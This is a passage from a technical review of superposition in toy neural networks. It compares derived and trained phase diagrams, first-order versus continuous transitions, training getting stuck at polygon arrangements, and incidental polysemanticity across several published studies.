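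For six features and three hidden numbers, where the other five features have importance 1, their formulas say that the network should ignore the extra feature when

v ≤ 10/(3k + 1)

and dedicate a dimension to it when

v ≥ 5(k − 1)/(2k + 4).

At k = 13, these limits are 0.25 and 2, and the extra feature's share of a dimension should rise smoothly between them. At k = 3, both limits equal 1. Scherlis and colleagues point out that any division that uses all the available dimensions is optimal at this point, the same kind of tie as in the dense case above. In their trained networks, the change is sudden when features are dense and gradual when they are rare, as predicted. This is a cleaner test than one that considers only three or four candidates, because the derivation covers every possible set of weights, but the predictions and results are again compared visually.

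When the original kind of network is trained with six features and five hidden dimensions, a sufficiently important feature gets its own dimension, as in the three-feature case. With three hidden dimensions, a feature can remain in superposition even when it is orders of magnitude more important than the others.

The two-feature formula suggests why. Six rare features fit into three dimensions as three antipodal pairs. If the network could free a dimension for the extra feature only by dropping an ordinary one, the extra feature would have to be about 2/p times as important as the others, or nearly 200 times at p = 0.01. Arranging the other five features as a pentagon adds less loss than dropping one, so the true threshold should be lower. A rough estimate still puts it in the tens.

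Sachan reports that the diagrams look quite different when the ReLU is replaced with other activation functions. Agreement between prediction and training for the ReLU network therefore doesn't show that the same boundary holds for other networks.

### When features have unequal densities

The derived diagrams vary the density of all the features together. Jain (2024), in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, gave each feature its own density. He trained networks with five features and two hidden dimensions in four scenarios, with eight seeds for each:

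- the most important feature appears most often
- the most important feature appears least often
- densities are random with respect to importance
- all features are equally important but have different densities.

The networks usually stored about three of the five features and never more than four. In the first scenario, important, common features tended to get dedicated dimensions. In the second, every stored feature was in superposition.

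Jain then trained networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions, and used the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared weights) to estimate how many features they stored. If each stored feature has a norm near 1, the square of the Frobenius norm is roughly the number of stored features. We calculated the squares below.

| Scenario | Reported norm | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Equal densities | 7.55 | 57 |
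| Most important feature most common | 4.98 | 25 |
| Most important feature rarest | 6.60 | 44 |
| Random densities | 5.75 | 33 |
| Equal importance, different densities | 6.43 | 41 |

Jain infers that networks will most likely store more features when the features have equal densities. The evidence for this is weak, because the number of stored features also depends on the average density. A fair comparison would hold the average density fixed while changing how much the features' densities differ.

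An experiment by Elhage and colleagues also counts against a general rule. They started with five equally important features, each with density 0.05, which form a regular pentagon in two dimensions. When they made one feature somewhat more or less common, the pentagon stretched, but the network still represented all five. The network dropped that feature only when it became rare enough, and then stored the other four as two antipodal pairs.

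Jain was surprised to get the opposite result in the fourth scenario. With equal importances, the networks failed to store a few of the most common features. The commenter mgfcatherall suggested that the networks leave these out because common features interfere with others most often. Another commenter, Jake Ward, suggested that the bias can handle a feature that is nearly always present. Jain thought this plausible but couldn't explain why it happened only when importances were equal.

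The loss formulas support both suggestions. Ignoring a feature with density q adds q/3 − q²/4 to the loss, which rises to a maximum at q = 2/3 and then falls. Ignoring a feature that is always present adds 0.083, less than the 0.104 added by ignoring one that is present half the time. Storing features with densities q and r as an antipodal pair with zero biases adds qr/3, so pairing a feature with a more common one also adds more loss.

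Consider three equally important features and one dimension. One feature has density a, the other two have a lower density r, and the network can store two of the three as a pair. Dropping the common feature gives the lower loss when

3a + 7r > 4.

With a = 0.9 and r = 0.3, the total loss is 0.128 if the network drops the common feature and 0.168 if it drops one of the others. If all three features are ten times rarer, dropping the common feature instead gives the higher loss, 0.028 compared with 0.011.

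This could reconcile the two experiments. Elhage and colleagues used rare features, for which the formula favours dropping the rarest, and their networks did so. Jain's networks would fit the same account if enough of their features were common, but the text of his post gives only the order of the densities in the fourth scenario. Unequal importances can easily override the effect, because the loss from ignoring a feature is multiplied by its importance. That may be why networks dropped the most common features only when all importances were equal.

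## How sharp are the boundaries?

Suppose we lower the density in small steps and find the best possible weights at each step. At a boundary, the length of the extra feature's arrow may jump from 0 to a larger value, which physicists call a first-order change. It may instead grow steadily from 0, which is a continuous change with a kink where the growth begins. An observed diagram may not show which kind of change occurs, because its colours are averages over trained networks on a coarse grid. The average can look steep where the best weights change smoothly, or gradual where they jump.

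Elhage and colleagues use "phase change" for any discontinuous change. Physicists often reserve the term for a discontinuity that appears only in an infinitely large system. The best weights for a two-weight network can jump even though the network is finite, because a tiny change in density can make a distant set of weights the best one. The stricter meaning matters for wide networks, where Guo and colleagues find that the fraction of represented features reaches 1 continuously and that the transition becomes truly sharp only in a large-size limit.

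### Crossing loss curves

Elhage and colleagues call the changes in the derived diagram first-order because the loss curves of two candidates cross at each boundary. In the two-feature network at I = 0.5, the curves cross at a density of p = 0.444. As density rises past this point, the lowest loss doesn't jump, but its slope drops from 0.222 to 0.056 as the best candidate changes from the antipodal pair to ignoring the extra feature.

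However, a fixed list of candidates always produces such a break, even if the true best weights change gradually. To find out whether they do, we have to let the weights vary.

Let the extra feature's arrow have any length s between 0 and 1, so that W = [1, −s], and suppose that the features are rare and the extra one is unimportant. Two kinds of error then dominate. When the extra feature appears alone, the network returns s²x₂ instead of x₂. When both features appear, the extra one lowers the first output by sx₂, or to zero if x₁ is smaller than that. Averaging the squares gives, approximately,

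L = (Ip/3)(1 − s²)² + p²(s²/3 − s³/6).

Ignoring the feature (s = 0) gives a loss of Ip/3. As the density falls, a nonzero s first matches this loss at p = (8 − 4√2)I, or about 2.34I, where s = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. The best solution therefore jumps from s = 0 to about 0.59 instead of 1. As the density falls further, the arrow lengthens continuously, reaching 0.75 at p = 2I and 0.92 at p = I. The boundary is also at a higher density than with arrows of fixed length, where it was at about p = 2I.

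This jump is weak. At the boundary, the loss rises by less than 1% between s = 0 and s = 0.59, so only a low barrier separates the two solutions.

McGrath's exact calculation, in his comment on the article by Elhage and colleagues, also shows both smooth and apparently discontinuous changes. He used the smooth change to explain the blurry corner. He also finds combinations of density and importance with two separate minima, and the transition between the antipodal pair and the confused solution appears to be a discontinuous one. Whether a boundary is first-order can therefore depend on where one crosses it, even in the smallest network.

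### The pentagon and the two pairs

The most direct evidence for a jump comes from the stretched pentagon experiment, in which Elhage and colleagues varied the density of one of five features and kept the other four at 0.05. The best solution switched from the pentagon to two antipodal pairs when that feature was about 2.5 times as rare as the others, at a density near 0.02.

The test relied on runs that gradient descent had left in the arrangement with the higher loss. When Elhage and colleagues plotted the losses of these runs alongside the best ones, each arrangement had its own curve, and the switch occurred where the two curves crossed. Some runs stayed in the higher-loss arrangement beyond the crossing, as water can remain liquid below its freezing point. If the pentagon had turned gradually into two pairs, those runs would have had no separate higher-loss arrangement to stay in.

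Roughly, the curves cross because two antipodal pairs leave out the fifth feature, while the pentagon stores it. The pairs' loss therefore includes a term of about q/3, where q is that feature's density, and the pentagon's loss depends much less on q. As q falls, the pairs' loss falls faster and eventually drops below the pentagon's.

This is stronger evidence than the two-feature diagrams because the curves come from trained networks rather than a list of candidates. It shows that first-order changes occur in trained ReLU networks, but it covers only one boundary at one baseline density, so other boundaries may not be first-order.

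There is also mathematical support for treating the polygons as distinct states. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* proves that several regular polygons are critical points of the loss when every input has exactly one non-zero feature. At a critical point, the loss has zero slope in every direction, although the point need not be a minimum. For six features in two dimensions, the pentagon has a loss of 0.069 and the hexagon 0.048. (The "Bayesian phase transitions" of the title are different. They are jumps in which solution a Bayesian learner favours as it receives more data, with the density held fixed.)

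### When a network can divide capacity freely

Scherlis and colleagues derive a continuous change for a different network, which must compute the sum of v_i x_i² from the squares of a few hidden numbers. They treat capacity, their name for D, as a limited resource. At the best allocation, giving a little more capacity to any partly stored feature would reduce the loss by the same amount.

Consider a feature with importance v and capacity D, and suppose that its arrow already has the best length for that capacity. A little more capacity then reduces the loss at the rate

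2[(κ − 1)v / ((κ − 3)D + 2)]²,

where κ is the kurtosis, written as k in the six-feature limits above.

If κ is above 3, this rate falls as D grows. Each addition of capacity lowers the loss less than the one before, so dividing a dimension among several features can reduce the total loss. If κ is below 3, the rate rises with D. Moving capacity from one feature to another that already has more then lowers the loss, so the best network gives each feature either a whole dimension or nothing. At κ = 3, the rate is constant, so any division is equally good for equally important features.

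Now let 2λ² be the rate at which all the partly stored features gain. This is the price of capacity, in the sense that a feature must reduce the loss at least this fast to deserve more. The symbol λ itself isn't the price, but it rises and falls with it. Setting the two rates equal gives

D = [(κ − 1)v/λ − 2] / (κ − 3).

For a given λ, capacity therefore rises linearly from 0 at v = 2λ/(κ − 1) to 1 at v = λ. It stays at 0 below that range and at 1 above it.

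For features whose non-zero values are spread evenly around zero, the kurtosis κ is 1.8/p, so sharing requires p < 0.6. At p = 0.1, κ is 18. A feature then begins to receive capacity when its importance reaches λ/8.5 and gets a whole dimension when its importance reaches λ, so sharing spans a factor of 8.5 in importance. At a given importance, the first small increment of capacity is worth about 72 times as much as the last.

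In the six-feature diagram the range is even wider at this density, from v = 0.18 to v = 2.1. The marginal value of capacity isn't fixed there, because as the extra feature takes up more capacity, less is left for the other five. v is also on a different scale from I. It multiplies the squared feature in the target, so the loss from ignoring a feature is proportional to v², and a factor of 8.5 in v is a factor of 72 in that loss.

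Above a density of p = 0.6, D jumps from 0 to 1 as the feature becomes more important. Below it, D changes continuously, with one kink where sharing begins and another where it ends. Scherlis and colleagues note the resemblance to physical systems in which a line of first-order changes gives way to a continuous transition at a critical point. They also point out differences, such as the kinks, and are unsure whether the usual mathematics of critical points has any useful counterpart here.

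The value p = 0.6 is close to the corner at p = 4/7 in the two-feature ReLU diagram only by coincidence. Shi and colleagues caution that applying the kurtosis threshold to another model requires specifying the moments, the centring and the objective. The features in the ReLU diagrams run from 0 to 1 and don't average to zero, and their kurtosis around the mean reaches 3 at p = 0.41 rather than 0.6.

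### Why the two networks behave differently

Scherlis and colleagues trained both kinds of network with six features. Their own network had three hidden dimensions, and they tried squaring, ReLU and GeLU (a smooth function similar to ReLU), changing the function in both the network and the target. They tried the same three functions in the copying network of Elhage and colleagues, with three and with five hidden dimensions.

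Scherlis and colleagues got the same general diagram from their own network with all three functions. Its boundaries were abrupt for dense features and gradual for rare ones. The copying network instead had a large region where D stayed close to 1/2. To show this region, they had to replace the contour line at 0.5 with two lines at 0.47 and 0.53.

These diagrams support the distinction between freely divided capacity and a few preferred arrangements, but they are weaker evidence about how sharp each boundary is. Scherlis and colleagues don't give the learning rate, the number of training steps or the number of runs, so we can't check how much unfinished training or averaging contributed to the smooth parts.

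In the squaring network, interference affects the loss only through the squared dot products between arrows. An overlap of −0.5 adds as much loss as one of +0.5, so opposite arrows have no special advantage. Scherlis and colleagues prove that a suitable set of arrows exists for any capacities between 0 and 1 that add up to the number of hidden dimensions, so the geometry allows a feature to have a capacity of 0.43 instead of 1/2 when that lowers the loss.

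In the copying network, the ReLU removes negative interference, so opposite arrows do have an advantage. With W = [1, −s], the extra feature has D = s²/(1 + s²), which reaches 1/2 when the arrows are equally long. In the example of a rare, unimportant feature, D jumps from 0 to about 0.26 at the boundary, then rises towards 1/2 as the density falls further.

The activation function can't be the whole explanation, since Scherlis and colleagues' network keeps its smooth sharing region when they replace squaring with ReLU. The task also matters, because their network adds everything into a single output, where errors from different features can cancel, while the copying network must get every output right separately.

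Scherlis and colleagues explain the difference in terms of blocks, which are groups of features whose arrows overlap only with others in the same group. When a network uses all its capacity, the capacities of the features in each block add up to a whole number of dimensions. One large block can divide its dimensions in any proportion, but the squared lengths of its arrows must then be proportional to their capacities. This constraint doesn't hurt the squaring network, because its best solution satisfies it anyway. Small blocks, such as antipodal pairs, restrict how the network can divide capacity but let it scale each block separately. Scherlis and colleagues suggest that this freedom helps the copying network.

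The two theories make different predictions about individual runs. Near a first-order boundary, runs in the same cell may split into two groups, with few or none in between. Where the change is continuous, each run should reach about the same intermediate D. Longer training and better optimisation should remove the mixture in the first-order case but not the intermediate values in the continuous case.

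### How averaging can imitate a gradual change

Suppose every run near a boundary ends with the extra feature's norm at either 0 or 1. If the share of runs that store the feature falls from 90% to 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% across five neighbouring cells, the average norms are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The diagram then shows a smooth gradient, as if the feature's vector had shortened gradually, although no network has a norm between 0 and 1.

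Averages of D have the same problem. If half the runs form an antipodal pair and half ignore the feature, the average is 1/4. But 1/4 can also be the correct value for every run under the theory of freely divided capacity. For instance, it is the best allocation when κ = 18 and v = 0.34λ.

The standard deviation of the norms across runs distinguishes these cases. It is 0.5 when half the norms are 0 and half are 1, and close to 0 when every run reaches the same intermediate solution. A histogram for each cell would be better, because it would also show unfinished runs.

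Elhage and colleagues discarded the run with the highest loss out of every ten, which by itself adds a small step in the average norm at the boundary. If five runs store the feature and five ignore it, the remaining nine have an average norm of 5/9 where storing it is better and 4/9 where ignoring it is better.

A coarse grid can also make a continuous change look like a jump. At p = 0.5, the formulas of Scherlis and colleagues predict that the extra feature, one of six, shares capacity when its importance is between 0.85 and 1.16. On a grid of 20 importances from 0.1 to 10, neighbouring values differ by a factor of about 1.27, so only one or two columns would fall within this range, and D would appear to go from 0 to 1 almost at once.

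### More phases inside the shared region

Diagrams with one colour for superposition also leave out boundaries between different ways of sharing. Elhage and colleagues looked for these in networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions. At each density, they calculated

D* = m / ‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖² is the sum of all the squared weights, which roughly counts the stored features. D* is therefore the number of dimensions per stored feature.

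As the features became rarer, D* levelled off near 1 and again near 1/2 instead of falling steadily. On the plateau at 1/2, the network stores about 60 features as 30 antipodal pairs over a wide range of densities. We would expect such a plateau inside a phase, where the best arrangement stays the same as the density changes.

Elhage and colleagues then plotted D for each feature separately and found more clusters:

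| D of each feature | Arrangement | Features | Dimensions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | tetrahedron | 4 | 3 |
| 2/3 | triangle | 3 | 2 |
| 1/2 | antipodal pair | 2 | 1 |
| 2/5 | pentagon | 5 | 2 |
| 3/8 | square antiprism (two squares, one twisted against the other) | 8 | 3 |

When five features share three dimensions, three of them form a triangle with D = 2/3 and the other two form an antipodal pair at right angles to it with D = 1/2, rather than all five having D = 3/5. Elhage and colleagues compare these arrangements to the many crystal forms of ice, which a simple phase diagram of water groups together as solid. Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, who co-wrote the article, add in a comment that the clusters are often cleaner when more features compete for space, especially if the features are very rare.

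The average D* can hide jumps even within one network. Suppose a pentagon replaces two of the 30 antipodal pairs, so that two dimensions hold five features instead of four. This change is discontinuous for the features involved, but D* falls only from 0.500 to about 0.492. If many groups changed this way at slightly different densities, the curve of D* would look like a smooth slope. The values of D for individual features would still fall into separate clusters at 1/2 and 2/5.

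## How much depends on where training starts?

Suppose a run has stored the ordinary feature and dropped the extra one, so that W = [1, 0], at a density where the antipodal pair would have a lower loss. The run can stay there if this solution is a local minimum. We can't determine whether it is one from the point where the two solutions' losses cross, because the solutions are far apart.

### When ignoring a feature stops being stable

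Take the two-feature network of Elhage and colleagues, hold W₁ at 1 and b₁ at 0, and move the extra feature's weight from 0 to −ε, where ε is small. Keep b₂ at its best value throughout. The outputs are then

ReLU(x₁ − εx₂) and ReLU(b₂ − εx₁ + ε²x₂).

The first output is now too low by εx₂ whenever both features are present, which adds ε²p²/3 to the loss. The second output was a constant, p/2. It now responds slightly to its own feature, but it also picks up −εx₁. Since b₂ is close to p/2 and ε is small, the ReLU doesn't cut anything off here. The average squared error is V[(1 − ε²)² + ε²], or about V(1 − ε²), where V = p/3 − p²/4 as before. The total loss therefore changes by

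ε²[p²/3 − I(p/3 − p²/4)].

The bracket is negative when

p < 4I/(4 + 3I).

Below that density, ignoring the extra feature is certainly not a minimum. At I = 0.1 this limit is 0.093, while the losses of the two fixed candidates cross at a density of 0.160. At I = 0.5 the limit is 0.364 and the crossing is at 0.444, and at I = 1 both are at 4/7. Between the limit and the crossing, the pair has a lower loss, but a run can stay in the state that ignores the extra feature.

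Letting W₁ and b₁ adjust as well raises the limit from 0.093 to about 0.098 at I = 0.1, because W₁ can grow a little to make up for what the extra feature subtracts from the first output.

If most runs in this band got stuck, the observed boundary at I = 0.1 would be about a tenth of the diagram's height away from the derived one, which should be visible. But the barrier that holds them there is very low. Further along the same path, with I = 0.1, the loss rises by less than 0.2% at p = 0.12 and less than 1% at p = 0.15 before it starts to fall. The rise ends early because the ReLU starts to remove the interference from the second output once εx₁ exceeds b₂. The randomness of the batches could easily carry a run over this barrier, which may be why the published diagrams show no obvious shift.

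The sign of the starting weight matters more. If the extra feature's weight is +ε, its value leaks into the first output every time it appears, not only when both features are present. The p²/3 in the bracket then becomes p/3, and the loss rises with ε at every density for any I up to 1. So once the ordinary feature is stored and the biases have settled, the extra weight shrinks towards zero if the two weights have the same sign. With exact gradients and very small steps, it never crosses zero, however rare the features are. Random batches can push it across, because the two features usually have some chance correlation within a batch, which pushes the weight in one direction or the other.

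### The order in which training visits the polygons

With two hidden dimensions, training can get stuck in many more places. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues mapped these places for six equally important features in the sparse limit, where each input has one non-zero feature. They then observed which of these places training visited.

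In that limit, the loss needs only two kinds of integral. Suppose output i has a bias b that is zero or negative, and feature j is the one present. With d = W_i·W_j, the output should be 0 but is ReLU(dx + b), and its average squared error is

(d + b)³/(3d) if d is larger than −b, and 0 otherwise.

Now suppose feature i itself is present, and let u be the squared length of its arrow. The output stays at zero until x reaches −b/u and then rises as ux + b. Its average squared error is

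(1/3)[(1 − u)² − 3(1 − u)b + 3b² + b³/u² + b³/u] if u is larger than −b, and 1/3 otherwise.

The loss is the sum of these terms over all outputs and inputs, divided by the number of features. Positive biases give similar expressions.

The best hexagon has arrows of length 1.32 and biases of −0.62. A feature with value 1 produces 1.13 at its own output and 0.25 at each neighbour's. The bias removes most of the leakage between arrows 60 degrees apart, but it also makes the network output zero for any feature value below about 0.35. The pentagon has shorter arrows, 1.17, and biases of only −0.28. The 4-gon, which is two antipodal pairs at right angles, needs no bias.

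Chen and colleagues prove that regular k-gons with 4 to 8 corners are critical points. For six features, they list 18 families of critical points, most of which are versions of the 4-gon. The versions differ in what happens to the features that the network doesn't store. An ignored feature's output can be the best constant, 1/12, which is the feature's average value, or it can always be zero because the feature's bias is negative.

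Training gets stuck in the second case, where output i is zero for every input. A small change to the output's bias has no effect on the loss, so gradient descent doesn't change it. The arrow W_i still affects the loss where it leaks into other outputs, but the gradients from those outputs can only reduce the leak, and none move the arrow towards storing its own feature. Chen and colleagues call such a unit "dead". In the sparse limit, feature i is dead whenever its bias is negative and larger in size than the squared length of W_i. A corner of a polygon can therefore be dead too, since its arrow may be too short to overcome the bias.

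A network whose biases all start at zero has no dead features at the first step. When feature i appears alone, its output is |W_i|²x_i, which is positive unless W_i is exactly zero.

For their main training experiment, Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 inputs and started each run at a 4-gon plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. They trained for 4,500 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 20, with a learning rate of 0.005. They chose this start so that runs would pass through high-loss critical points early and the transitions would be easy to see. We can therefore learn from these runs which routes are possible, but not how common each would be from small random weights.

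The loss fell in steps. Each plateau matched one of the catalogued critical points, and the arrangement of the arrows changed quickly between plateaus. Chen and colleagues show seven runs, out of 30 seeds, that moved from one critical point to another, and they say no others did. In three of the seven, a 4-gon became a pentagon.

A feature is live if its output can still be positive. At each step of the routes they list, shown in the table below, a live feature that the network was not storing takes over a dead corner or, if none are left, adds a new corner. The number of live features stays the same, and the network ends up storing exactly those features. We calculated the final losses from the formula above.

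| Live corners at the start | Live ignored features at the start | End of the route | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4-gon with two dead corners | 0.222 |
| 1 | 2 | 4-gon with one dead corner | 0.167 |
| 2 | 2 | complete 4-gon | 0.111 |
| 3 | 2 | pentagon | 0.069 |

On this reading, the lowest loss a run can reach depends mainly on how many features are live when it starts. A hexagon, which has a loss of 0.048, needs all six. One observed transition is an exception, in which the pentagon's sixth output became live again in some runs and settled at the constant 1/12, lowering the loss to 0.062. Even then, the sixth feature did not gain an arrow in any run that Chen and colleagues report.

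In a second experiment, 400 runs started from weights drawn at random from a Bayesian posterior, which is a probability distribution over weights given the data seen so far. Their starting points were widely scattered, but the runs settled on the same set of plateaus.

### What a Bayesian learner would prefer

The posterior provides a useful comparison because it doesn't have to travel anywhere. It gives each arrangement a probability, regardless of whether gradient descent could reach one from another. For n training inputs, Chen and colleagues approximate the score of an arrangement by

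nL + K log n + a constant,

and the lowest score wins. L is the loss, and K, the local learning coefficient, measures how precisely the weights must be set to stay at that loss. The constant comes mostly from the assumption that large weights are unlikely beforehand. K is 7 for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon, because the pentagon's dead sixth feature leaves three numbers (two weights and a bias) free to vary.

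With little data, the simpler pentagon has the better score. As n grows, the term nL dominates and the hexagon scores better. The formula predicts the switch at n = 601, and Chen and colleagues saw it between 600 and 700 when they sampled from the posterior.

Chen and colleagues never saw a pentagon turn into a hexagon during training, even though their training sets had 1,000 inputs, a size at which the posterior strongly favours the hexagon. They suggest that the transition may be possible but very unlikely at any given step.

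The order also differs. Training went from the 4-gon to the pentagon and then, in some runs, to the pentagon with a live sixth output. By the same scoring formula, that last arrangement scores better than the plain pentagon only from about n = 1,600, long after the hexagon has begun to score better than both, so it never has the highest posterior probability. Chen and colleagues propose that every transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart. They don't claim that every Bayesian transition has a counterpart in training, and they give the missing step from pentagon to hexagon as an example of one that doesn't.

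### The same network from two starts

One way to tell a wrong prediction from a stuck run is to train the same network from the predicted solution and from a different starting point. Neubauer and Assis did this in a post on the forum LessWrong, again with six features and two hidden dimensions. They ran 200 seeds from each start at each of ten sparsities, from S = 1 down to 0.426, for a total of 4,000 runs. Every run lasted 20,000 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.005 and no weight decay.

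One set of runs started from a hexagon with arrows of length √2 and biases of −1, and the other started from a 4-gon with random noise added.

Unlike in the inputs used so far, every feature in theirs is either 0 or 1, and at least one is always 1. The sparsity S sets how often the others are zero. At S = 1, every input has exactly one feature present, and at S = 0.964, the average is about 1.2. If the features were independent at that sparsity, 80% of inputs would be empty, so these values of S don't correspond directly to the same values on the diagrams in earlier sections.

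The table lists the lowest-loss arrangements that Neubauer and Assis found. We calculated the middle column, taking S as the chance that each of the other five features is zero.

| Sparsity S | Features present, on average | Lowest-loss arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.964 to 1 | 1.0 to 1.2 | hexagon |
| 0.938 | 1.3 | pentagon, symmetric about one axis |
| 0.892 | 1.5 | pentagon or 4-gon, nearly tied |
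| 0.811 | 1.9 | various 4-gons |
| 0.671 | 2.6 | triangles and 4-gons, with up to two negative biases |
| 0.426 | 3.9 | pentagon with all biases positive, or hexagon and triangle |

The last row has two entries because the post is inconsistent. Its list of results names pentagons with positive biases, but a later passage describes a hexagon with positive biases and a triangle, both with an average error a little above 0.15. In that triangle, one feature has a dimension to itself and the other five share the remaining one. Neubauer and Assis think a run gets stuck there if one of its biases starts fairly large.

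The starting point mattered most when features were rare. Hexagons are the best arrangement from S = 0.964 upwards, but runs that started at a noisy 4-gon seldom reached them. At S = 0.993, according to the post, the lowest-loss run from this start was a pentagon whose sixth feature had collapsed almost to zero. If so, none of those 200 runs reached a hexagon, and neither discarding the worst tenth of the runs nor keeping only the best one would have helped. An observed diagram built from these runs would show a pentagon where the hexagon is optimal, and the spread of the losses would give no sign that a better arrangement exists.

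The gap was smaller for denser inputs. Runs that started as hexagons usually left that shape (at S = 0.811, for example, the hexagon turned into a 4-gon) and ended close to the best loss found. The best runs from the noisy 4-gon ended in a similar range. Starting from the sparse optimum did not guarantee a low loss either. At S = 0.426, some of those runs stopped at a 4-gon with a loss of about 0.25, while others reached 0.15.

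Networks that started from the noisy 4-gon had a higher average loss, which Neubauer and Assis attribute mainly to dead features. These networks often had one or more of them. A feature that started with a small weight and a large negative bias tended to stay dead until the end of training. In one run at S = 0.426, three of the six features collapsed this way. The hexagon start avoids the problem because each arrow has a squared length of 2 and a bias of only −1, so all six features are live from the first step.

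The training settings probably made escape harder. Each run used all 1,024 of its fixed inputs in every batch, so each epoch was a single step with no batch noise. Chen and colleagues used batches of 20, and their runs took 225,000 noisy steps in 4,500 epochs. In a few runs with a larger step size, 0.05, Neubauer found hexagons more often. The finding that hexagons are rare therefore applies to this start combined with these settings.

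### The hexagon that the earlier list left out

Neubauer and Assis call their hexagon the global minimum and note that it differs from the one Chen and colleagues analysed. They report Chen's explanation that the earlier classification left their hexagon out because it lies on a boundary where the loss formula isn't smooth. This makes it sound as if the earlier work missed a better solution.

The √2 hexagon reconstructs a feature perfectly when its value is 1. If feature 1 has that value, output 1 is 2 − 1 = 1. Its two neighbours have dot products of 1 with it, so their outputs are ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, and the other outputs are also zero. But if the feature has the value 0.5, output 1 is ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, and the network loses the feature entirely. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the loss formula gives this hexagon a loss of 1/12, or 0.083, which is higher than the pentagon's 0.069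 and the 0.048 of the hexagon that Chen and colleagues found. The √2 hexagon isn't a resting point for such data, since raising the biases slightly lowers the loss.

So the two hexagons belong to different problems. If features are only ever 0 or 1 and just one is present at a time, two dimensions can hold any number of features without error. The arrows only need to be long enough for a negative bias to bring the neighbours' outputs to zero while leaving the right output at exactly 1. For six features, the shortest length that works is √2. This fails for features with intermediate values, because the same bias also sets small values of the feature itself to zero. The shapes in the table above are therefore not predictions for the evenly spread values that Elhage and colleagues used.

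Neubauer and Assis acknowledge that the project was rough. They first gave each feature an independent chance of being present, forgot they had done so, and were confused by their results before settling on inputs with at least one feature present. They describe themselves as "sometimes just doing stuff" and do not plan to continue. They also estimated the local learning coefficient throughout training and found that it was generally higher for solutions with lower loss, but they warn that its absolute values depend heavily on the estimator's settings. They don't report in the text of their post how often each start reached each shape, but they have published the weights of every run, so someone else could count.

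### Overlap with room to spare

In all the cases so far, the network had too few dimensions, and an unlucky start made it store fewer features than it could have. The start can also make features share a dimension when the network has enough dimensions for every feature to have its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity. (A polysemantic neuron is one that responds to several unrelated features.)

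Their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes a network of the same form as before, but without biases. Each input contains exactly one feature, with the value 1. There are 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 hidden dimensions. Training adds an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the hidden numbers.

The result requires the penalty, which favours arrows that lie along a single axis, where each axis is one neuron. Without the penalty, we could rotate all the arrows together and nothing would change, so it would mean little to say that two features share a particular hidden neuron.

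If we look at one feature's arrow and ignore the others, the reconstruction error makes each of its weights grow at a rate proportional to (1 − |W_i|²) times the weight's current size. The penalty shrinks every weight at the same constant rate, α. Weights larger than α/(1 − |W_i|²) grow, and smaller ones shrink. This threshold rises as the arrow's length approaches 1, so more weights shrink to zero until only one remains. The remaining weight is usually the one that was largest at the start.

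Two features may have their largest starting weight on the same neuron. With m neurons, this happens to a given pair with probability 1/m. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and one or both soon lose that neuron. If the signs are opposite, the features stay together as an antipodal pair. Half of the collisions are of this harmless kind. With n features there are about n²/2 pairs, so we should expect about

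n²/(4m)

neurons that hold two features each. For 256 features, that is 64 neurons when m = 256 and 4 neurons when m = 4,096. The trained networks followed this trend, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate. Avoiding such pairs by adding neurons would be expensive, since the expected number only falls to one at about 16,000 neurons, or 64 per feature.

However, these networks' solutions are no worse, because the shared and dedicated arrangements have exactly the same loss when two features never appear together. An antipodal pair then makes no errors, and the L1 penalty is the same whether the two arrows lie on one axis or on two. The starting weights determine which arrangement training reaches.

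A reader who commented on the report predicted that the effect would shrink sharply, perhaps to nothing, if features sometimes appeared together. One of its authors agreed that the result depends on this assumption but considered it fairly realistic, since most unrelated features rarely coincide. If both features in an antipodal pair are present with probability p², the formulas for rare features from the earlier sections show that turning one arrow by a small angle θ towards an unused dimension lowers the interference loss by about p²θ²/6. Without an L1 penalty, the pair is therefore unstable, and training should separate the two features. With the penalty, turning the arrow off its axis also increases the penalty term in proportion to θ, which outweighs the reduction in interference loss when θ is small. The penalty can then hold the pair in place even though separate dimensions would give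 a lower loss.

This suggests the standard toy model, which has no L1 penalty, should seldom show incidental overlap when it has more dimensions than it needs. Lecomte and colleagues also found that noise in the hidden neurons can have the same effect as the penalty, so the mechanism isn't limited to one kind of training.

Shi and colleagues conclude from this work that we can't tell why a neuron responds to several features just by seeing that it does. In particular, we can't infer that the network stores more features than it has dimensions. The sum of the features' D values can help identify the cause. In a network with 256 features, 256 neurons and 64 accidental pairs, 128 features have D = 1/2 and the other 128 have D = 1. The values add up to 192, which leaves 64 dimensions unused. When features share because dimensions are scarce, no dimensions are left unused.

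## How do learning rate, weight decay and training length change the result?

Even a run with a good start needs enough steps to reach the predicted solution. How many it needs depends on the density, so if every cell in the diagram is trained for the same number of steps, some may be fully trained and others only partly trained.

### Superposition that disappears with more training

Mohamed Abdessalem Bal ran into this problem when he reproduced the phase diagram for *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*. His networks have 20 hidden dimensions and 20, 40, 80 or 160 equally important features. He trained three seeds at each of seven sparsities between S = 0 and S = 0.99, at first for 1,500 steps per run. He called a feature dedicated if its D was above 0.9, and superposed if its D was between 0.1 and 0.9.

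With 20 features, every feature can have its own dimension and the loss can reach zero, so we know the right answer. But about 8% of the features (roughly 5 of the 60 in the three networks) looked superposed at S = 0.95, and about 82% (roughly 49) did at S = 0.99. When Bal retrained these cells for 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension.

The problem would have been hard to see from the loss alone. At S = 0.99, a network that stores the 20 features as ten antipodal pairs has a loss of 0.0003, while one that stores nothing has a loss of 0.066. Leaving all the features in pairs therefore adds only about 0.5% of the starting loss.

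Bal attributes this to rare features seldom producing a gradient. We can calculate the slowdown for plain gradient descent. If a feature's arrow has length w and doesn't overlap with any other, the feature's loss at zero bias is (p/3)(1 − w²)². A short arrow therefore grows at a rate of 4p/3, which is five times slower at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.05.

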